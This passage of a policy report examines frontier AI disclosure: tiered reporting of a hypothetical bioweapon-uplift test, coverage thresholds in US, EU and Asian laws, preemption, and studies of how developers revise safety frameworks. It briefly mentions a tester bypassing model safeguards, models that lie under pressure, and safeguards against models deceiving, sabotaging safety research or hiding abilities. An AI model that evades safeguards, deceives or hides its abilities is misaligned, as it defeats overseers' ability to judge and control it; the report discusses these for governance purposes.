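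The developer might also argue that California's law does not cover the result. The law defines catastrophic risk partly in terms of "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, and it excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. But a large developer has to summarise the risk assessments it carries out under its framework and their results. If this test was part of such an assessment, its result belongs in the report even if it is reassuring.

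The public version could read like this:

> The company tested whether the model helps people without laboratory training complete one step in producing a dangerous virus. Twelve of 30 people succeeded with the model and the internet, and six of 30 with the internet alone. The test was too small to distinguish no effect from a large one. The model's safeguards were off during this test. With them on, the model refused to help, but a tester got past them after nine hours. The company has since fixed that weakness. It is withholding the name of the virus, the task and the transcripts from the public because they could help an attacker. The regulator and an outside evaluator have them.

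The company should add its reasons for releasing the model anyway. With this much detail, a biologist could object that 60 people were too few, and a journalist could ask why the company did not run a larger test first. People with bad intentions can also learn from the notice that the model might be worth trying. That is a real drawback, but probably a small one, because they could try the model themselves once it is released. The company should publish the sentence about the tester only after fixing the weakness.

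The regulator should receive everything relevant to the danger, early enough to act before release. That includes the virus and the task, the individual scores, the method the tester used to get past the safeguards, and a random selection of transcripts. Its staff need these to judge whether the stand-in task resembles the real one and whether the fix works. The most hazardous pages may be safer if officials read them at the developer's office, because each extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

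Current rules fall short of this. Under the EU Code, the AI Office might not see the report until the model goes on sale, or even later. In California, the public summary would be the only mandatory disclosure of this result, because the confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services cover only models' internal use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, and CSIS lists five developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, that have agreed with it to testing before release, but these agreements are voluntary.

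An outside evaluator needs access to the model, with and without safeguards, as well as the test materials and the raw data. It can then repeat the test with more people or try to get past the new fix. It does not need the training recipe or the company's business plans. Under California's law, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it and so does not trigger a public report, which removes one possible obstacle. The evaluator should also be free to publish its conclusion, with the dangerous details left out. Otherwise the public would learn only that an evaluation took place.

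The company should quickly and privately share the method for getting past the safeguards with rival developers, because the same method may work on their models. It should also share the design of the test so that they can run it on their own models and compare the results. Signatories of the Code of Practice already recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods. The company should not tell rivals how it made its model so good at biology, because that would eliminate its lead and spread the dangerous ability to more models.

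### What tiered disclosure leaves unsolved

Tiering removes much of the apparent conflict between openness and security, but not all of it, because someone still has to decide what goes in each tier. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will decide what to publish and what to share privately until people understand the risks of disclosure better, which leaves each decision to the company with the most to lose from the disclosure.

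A confidential tier can also hide weak evidence. In the example, the company could publish only the sentence "testing found no statistically significant help to novices" and leave the number of participants in the confidential file. Readers might then assume the trial was large and convincing. The sample size wouldn't help a weapon-maker, so it should be public, along with how the developer measured success and whether the safeguards were on. None of the three sets of rules explicitly requires developers to publish these facts about the quality of their evidence.

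The trusted recipient may lack the staff to assess what it receives. A model report with every relevant test result and random transcripts is a lot to read, and judging it takes specialists in biology and computer security whom AI companies also want to hire. If nobody at the regulator has time to read the report, the developer has complied with the rule but the public is no safer. The recipient may also lack independence, since an evaluator that needs the company's permission to test the next model has a reason to judge this one leniently. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may struggle to confirm a report about internal models without access to them. This is true even for a regulator with the unredacted text.

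Even a capable and independent recipient may be unable to tell anyone what it found. EU confidentiality rules cover what developers send to the AI Office, and California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether a regulator read the material and was satisfied or never read it.

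A partial remedy would be to require the regulator or evaluator that receives each file to publish a short statement on it. The statement would confirm receipt of the full version, say whether the public summary was fair and the redactions justified, and report any action taken. It would reveal nothing about the virus, and the official signing it would have to read the file first.

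## Which developers must disclose, and to which government

Thousands of companies and universities train AI models, but hardly any of these could help someone cause a catastrophe. If every developer had to write a safety framework, regulators would spend most of their time reading about harmless systems. Lawmakers therefore set thresholds that limit the heaviest duties to a few companies. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 (text archived by AGORA) that they want to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

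Developers also need to know which governments they have to report to. A company can train a model in California and sell it in Paris and Seoul, and American politicians disagree about whether Congress or the states should regulate such models.

### The thresholds in the statutes

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a corporate group above the threshold cannot avoid the upper tier by putting its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

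All frontier developers have to publish a short report when they release a model, with details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They also have to report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state summaries about internal use. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers, so the state has much less leverage over a small developer that ignores its duties.

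According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the New York legislature's original bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version instead has the same two tiers as California's law.

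Unlike SB 53, the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and share the office's costs. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

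Illinois uses the same two numbers, 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law.

The EU AI Act places some documentation duties on every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can contest this presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

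The FRONTIER bill, H.R. 9925, would create three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer also has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

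The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework, registration and a yearly audit, and very large ones would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously.

| Law or bill | Who has duties | Who has heavier duties | Government recipient |
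|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Those with revenue above $500 million | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
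| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Those whose models exceed 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | AI Office |
| FRONTIER bill, as introduced in July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Two further tiers, by revenue and AI spending | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

### Working out a model's training compute

A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. A common approximation is:

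compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters.

Suppose a company plans a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens of training data. Pretraining, the initial stage of training, would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. This is 4% below the American threshold, but the model would pass the European one after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the way through. The formula is too rough to establish whether the model would stay below the American threshold, because it omits some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which can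 add several per cent.

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse dangerous requests. SB 53 also counts the computing power used for this training, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other material modifications. If the later training takes 3 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.26 × 10^26 and the company is a frontier developer. If the company plans both stages from the start, it qualifies on the first day of pretraining, because the definition covers anyone who intends to use that much computing power.

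The result is less clear if two companies share the work. One could pretrain a model and publish the weights, and another could download them and finish the training. Together they would have used more than 10^26 operations, but neither would have used that many itself. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so each company could argue that the law does not apply to it. The statute also does not mention the computing power used to generate synthetic training data with another model, which can be considerable.

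### Three harder cases

A hypothetical laboratory has raised $10 billion from investors, spent $2 billion of it on AI development in the past three years, and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but it sells nothing. Under the three state laws, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because it has no revenue, so it would not need a safety framework. If it used the model only for its own research, it would not have to publish the short report either, since that is due when a developer releases a model. It would still have to report a critical safety incident.

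The FRONTIER bill would treat this laboratory in much the same way. The bill ties coverage partly to "substantial AI research and development investments", as Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, put it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But a company must pass both the spending test and the revenue test to move up a tier, and this laboratory has no revenue. If it earned $60 million, it would become a large developer under the bill but remain a small one in California.

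Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. None of the three state laws would require it to publish anything about catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER bill would not apply either, because the model is below their compute thresholds and revenue matters only for developers above them. But the model's training compute is four times the European threshold, so the company would have to give the AI Office a full account of the model's systemic risks unless it could rebut the presumption that the model poses them.

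Suppose a company in Hangzhou, China, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posts the weights online. California's SB 53 has no exception for open weights or foreign companies, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. On paper, California therefore requires the company to produce a transparency report, and also a framework if its corporate group earns more than $500 million. New York's law covers models operating "in whole or in part" in the state, so it may apply if a copy runs on a server in Manhattan.

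These duties can be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. California's attorney general would have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over the company, and then collect a penalty from a business that might have no American staff or assets. A judgment would not remove copies of the model that people had already downloaded. The EU has a little more leverage, because a foreign developer that wants to sell in Europe generally has to appoint a representative there, and open-weight models with systemic risk get no exemption from the safety duties. But enforcement by all these governments depends on the company wanting to do business in their territory.

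### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. For AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, it requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report what they have done to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies report mainly to the ministry, so the public may learn little. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

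China's main rules on generative AI, which date from August 2023, have no compute threshold. A company that offers a service to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. The rules do not apply to a developer that uses its model only for internal research. They are stricter than the American laws in requiring an assessment, but the government is mainly concerned with what chatbots tell the Chinese public. It publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments.

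The UK has no statute that requires frontier developers to disclose their safety plans or test results. Its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests models under agreements with the companies. Ministers said in July 2024 that they would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but the system still depends on the companies' cooperation.

### What a threshold should measure

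California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are sensible considerations for any threshold, but it matters most that the threshold picks out the models that could do serious harm.

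Training compute does well on most criteria for deciding which developers must disclose. A company has to reserve chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. But compute is harder for outsiders to check, because most leading American developers no longer publish the number of parameters in their models or the number of tokens they train on.

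The main objection to using compute as the threshold is that efficient methods can produce a capable model with much less of it. For example, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet V3 was the basis for R1, which rivalled the best American models at mathematics when it came out a month later. A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and get much of the larger model's ability with little compute.

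A fixed threshold can also become too low. As chips improve, companies well behind the frontier will train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the law will start to burden the kind of developer that California wanted to spare. Officials therefore need the power to raise or lower the threshold. The FRONTIER bill would let the new Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models if they became dangerous.

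Revenue is easy to verify, at least for listed companies, and shows who can afford a compliance department. But it has little to do with danger, since a laboratory with no sales can still build a dangerous model. It also lags behind a company's growth. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose sales take off in January may not count as a large developer until the following January. A company that can train a frontier model can surely afford to document its tests sooner, though the delay may be reasonable for a shop that has to install new equipment to comply with a rule.

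Spending on AI development measures a company's resources better than revenue does, because it also accounts for laboratories funded by investors. But private companies rarely publish detailed accounts, and a firm could dispute whether a new data centre counts as AI development. Spending thresholds also go out of date as training gets cheaper. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have covered models that either met the 10^26-operation test or had more than $100 million in computing costs. The FRONTIER bill instead requires high spending, high compute and some revenue together.

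Capability is closest to what lawmakers care about. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the number of operations used to train it hardly matters. But nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. If disclosure duties applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, a developer could avoid them by not testing its models. Companies would also argue about which test to use.

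The EU has the best answer so far. Compute works well as a simple way to decide which developers must test and report, and the Commission can also designate dangerous models below the threshold. It will know least about those models, but it could rely on outside researchers for released ones, particularly those with open weights. American lawmakers could add a similar power and impose heavier duties on developers that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold, rather than both. A rich laboratory that meets only one would then need a safety framework.

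### The dispute between Washington and the states

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are called preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to CSIS, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and SB 53 took effect the next month.

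In March 2026, the administration asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft on 4 June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats publicly opposed it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

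On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER bill. It would prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate the people who use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and enforce the federal rules.

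Obernolte and Trahan argued that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. Their argument has some merit, because a catastrophe would cross state borders and one federal agency could probably afford better specialists than several state offices. More states may also add their own rules, since CSIS includes bills from Michigan and Massachusetts in its comparison.

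But the patchwork is small so far. The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a common regulatory model. Disclosure rules are also easier to combine than rules on how to build a car. A developer can put everything the three states require into one document, and SB 53 expressly accepts a longer report that contains the required facts. California could also let companies meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one were at least as strict. Uniform rules would save companies some legal fees, but companies would face a serious problem only if two states imposed incompatible requirements.

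Defenders of the state laws worry more about what would replace them. At the Illinois signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar rules because many of them were captive to special interests, Capitol News Illinois reported. A weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws could leave the public with less information than before. The July bill also did not tie preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties as unconstitutional compelled speech, the ban on state rules might remain with no federal rules to replace them.

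Most of this disagreement is about whether federal law should set a minimum that every developer must meet and states can add to (a floor), or prevent states from requiring more (a ceiling). For disclosure, a floor seems clearly better while the rules are this new, because nobody yet knows which reports will be useful, and a state can correct a mistake faster than Congress can.

Politicians moved towards this view in the autumn. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September still combined preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged senators to set a strong federal minimum standard and preserve the states' right to add to it. The same day, Everett and Gold (2026) judged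 in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of legislation before the midterm elections had essentially gone. In October, the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it much weaker than the FRONTIER bill.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement gave no compute or revenue threshold. The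 same day, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER bill that no longer preempts stronger state laws. Obernolte has not signed on, though Trahan says they are still talking.

A full discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed in early December, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three serious bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Neither bill would displace stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, a long delay for an industry that releases new models every few weeks.

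Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so preemption on last summer's terms now looks unlikely, but passing a strong federal law will still be difficult. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. They include H.R. 9925, for which LegiScan records no action since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The sponsors will have to start again, and they will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current bills. American developers will therefore owe their main legal disclosure duties to the states for at least the first months of 2027.

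## Publishing safety plans

The governments at Bletchley asked developers to be transparent about their plans, which include safety frameworks. A framework is useful to outsiders only if it is specific enough that the company could violate it, and if outsiders can tell when the company has changed it.

### From a threshold to a promised action

SB 53, in the text archived by AGORA, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. Companies have their own names for these documents. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, but the main ingredients are similar:

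- Capability thresholds describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
- Tests are meant to establish whether a model has reached a threshold. The developer should explain when it will run them and what result counts.
- Consequences are the steps the developer promises to take if a model does reach a threshold, such as adding safeguards, tightening security or delaying the release.
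- Governance covers who makes these decisions, who can challenge them and how the developer will revise the framework.

Meta published the second version of its framework in 2026, and Zhu quotes the clause on high-risk models. Meta first tests a new model without its safeguards. If the results suggest that the model has crossed the "high" threshold, Meta promises not to deploy it externally unless it has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The previous version of the framework described the "high" threshold as significant help towards a catastrophic outcome.

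This is a real commitment, since Meta would break it by releasing such a model with barely tested safeguards. But the clause does not define strong evidence, so Meta decides what counts. It also restricts only external deployment, so it would not stop Meta's own staff from using the model. And the framework does not include the test results a reader would need to check whether Meta kept its commitment.

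### What developers owe under the law and the Hiroshima process

California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. They include thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to safety incidents and the risks of using models internally. However, a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The law does not set a threshold or prescribe what should happen when a model crosses one. For example, a developer could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it will consider using them case by case.

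Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore follow a weaker plan for almost a month before the public learned of it.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* also applies its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation to a developer that fails to follow its own framework, which makes the developer's voluntary commitments legally binding. Only the Attorney General can sue, so a watchdog group that finds a violation has to persuade that office to act.

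Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. According to Zhu, every update they send to the AI Office needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

In February 2025, the OECD launched a voluntary reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Organisations fill in a common questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations filed in the first round that spring, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. The shared questions make companies easier to compare than a dozen frameworks with different structures would. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a company can describe its practices in general terms without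 committing to anything.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published since the Seoul summit. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and gave the passages behind each score, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

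Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | What the criteria cover | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
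| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unforeseen dangers, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list, such as biological weapons and hacking. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Companies mostly addressed the danger of developers losing control of a model by describing research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

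The companies also scored poorly on governance. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in any detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer, a role common in banks. A company could fix these gaps within months without any scientific breakthrough, so the low scores are harder to excuse than those for measuring poorly understood dangers.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the criteria. Three of the assessors, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, had also helped design the risk management scheme behind those criteria. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI could reasonably dismiss a score of 18%. The peer ceiling is more persuasive because it shows that companies leave out many commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

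Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies had written down, not how well the measures work or whether staff carry them out. A cautious company with a short document would score badly. At least six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, have revised their frameworks since the assessment, so its scores are partly out of date.

### How companies change their promises

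Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) is about those revisions. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the same twelve companies' frameworks, along with the changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements in which the companies described their changes. Seven companies had at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these companies.

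A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what will happen as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence with the same force is not. Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Four real changes show how the classification works:

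| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Company's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
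| Google DeepMind | A threshold at which AI progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | The same, but from "historical rates" and without the figure | Thresholds "sharpened" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No mention | Silent |

Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) / all material changes

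lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

If these four changes made up a single revision, the strict rate would be 3/4, or 75%, and the lenient rate 1/4, or 25%.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account from the company. The other four all belonged to xAI, which published none. In the eight pairs, Zhu counted 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which does not, is 30%. For the partially announced changes, about a third of the total, a reader would know roughly where to look but not what had changed.

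Longer explanations did not necessarily identify a larger share of the changes. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, it published more than 14,000 words about the revision but identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. For example, it did not mention that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind described its latest revision in 358 words and identified about half of the changes.

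Zhu also found that companies weakened, removed or moved out of the framework 75% of the existing commitments they materially changed. This figure includes commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and is 70% without them. Companies also added 173 commitments, about a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Counting these additions, a little under half of all material changes were weakenings.

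Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies usually mentioned the general subject of either kind of change, but were less likely to make the direction clear when they had weakened a commitment. Zhu does not claim that this was deliberate. The staff who write changelogs may emphasize additions because they are proud of them.

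### How far to trust the figures

Zhu, the only human coder, had also written the coding rules and the hypothesis. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the results. Their codes agreed well with Zhu's on whether a change was material, but less well on whether it was announced or only partially announced. On that second question, agreement for two newer Claude models fell below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Claude also helped to grade the framework of its own developer, which is awkward, though there is little sign of favouritism in Anthropic's strict rates of 56% and 67%.

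The lenient rate is particularly fragile. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, mostly because many silent changes were reclassified as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but it is a harsh standard, since it treats Microsoft's line about its update cadence the same as no mention at all. It also depends on how finely one divides a document into commitments, and was 49% when Zhu counted sections instead.

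Zhu doesn't compare these rates with those in other industries, so they may be normal for corporate policies. Still, the finding that a reader can't rely on a company's summary holds after all these corrections. Even a rate of 49% would be poor for a document that regulators use to hold a company to its commitments.

### Listing every change

Zhu proposes a legal duty to list each material change and its direction. California requires a company to explain why its framework changed, but a company can write a good explanation without mentioning half of the changes. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would also satisfy the proposed duty. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose summaries did not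 identify two of them.

A redline takes almost no effort to produce, but it mixes important edits with trivial ones and includes no explanation of what they mean. A list of material changes is more useful to a busy reader, but the company would have to judge which changes are material and could get some wrong. Publishing both would work best, because readers could check the list against the redline.

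The duty would be unnecessary if both versions were always available, since anyone could compare them using free software. But Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the web address or version label, and could not retrieve three other known versions. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework, so nobody outside the company can check that framework's changelog. A law should therefore also require companies to keep old versions online, each with its own number and date.

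### Flexible plans and vague promises

Developers need to be able to change their plans, because they are preparing for abilities that no model has yet, with tests that may turn out to be useless. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. By version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. It now promises to delay development as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead. It said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". Because the change was published, readers who think it was a bad decision can argue with it, which is better than relying on a promise the company no longer intends to keep.

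California and the EU both let a developer weaken its safety framework if it publishes or reports the new version and gives reasons, so the need for flexibility is a poor argument against disclosure.

The worry about vague promises is more serious. In California, a company can pay a penalty for breaking a precise promise, but it can hardly break a vague one. A careful lawyer will therefore prefer "as appropriate" to a number. There are signs of this in the frameworks:

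- Until June 2026, xAI's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It then replaced this number with a general procedure for judging whether risks are acceptable.
- Microsoft halved the frequency of its reviews and gave alignment with "regulatory obligations" as the reason. The legal minimum of one review a year had become its target.
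- Anthropic once planned security audits with independent checks of its risk assessments and tests by renowned experts. Its compliance framework now has a broader statement that it regularly tests its security controls and has outsiders review them.

These examples do not prove that the law caused the vagueness. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases like "may consider" before SB 53 took effect. In Zhu's data, 78% of changes before 2026 weakened a commitment, compared with 72% afterwards. This shows no sign of a rush to weaken commitments, though there were too few revisions to rule one out. Precise commitments also do not guarantee safety, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed under xAI's old threshold.

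Some frameworks also contain a less defensible kind of flexibility. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind may now consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. A company's restraint does achieve less if the same ability is available elsewhere, but if every company reasons this way, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

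The best answer to vague promises is to require a minimum level of detail from every developer, so that no company gains by being vague. A law could require each developer to set thresholds that an outsider could test, name the person who decides, and state what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Developers could still revise these choices. California could move in this direction as it implements SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the decisions the state faces. The report describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own practices while public bodies verify their claims, but officials can't verify much if a company promises only to act appropriately.

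### Accusations against OpenAI

The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required for such a model. These safeguards are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

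OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and had relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

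OpenAI may have always intended this interpretation, but it published the clarification alongside the model that the stricter reading would have constrained. If it had amended the framework first, readers could have judged the change on its merits. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's claim that it complied. But the exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so a court would still have to decide what the disputed words required.

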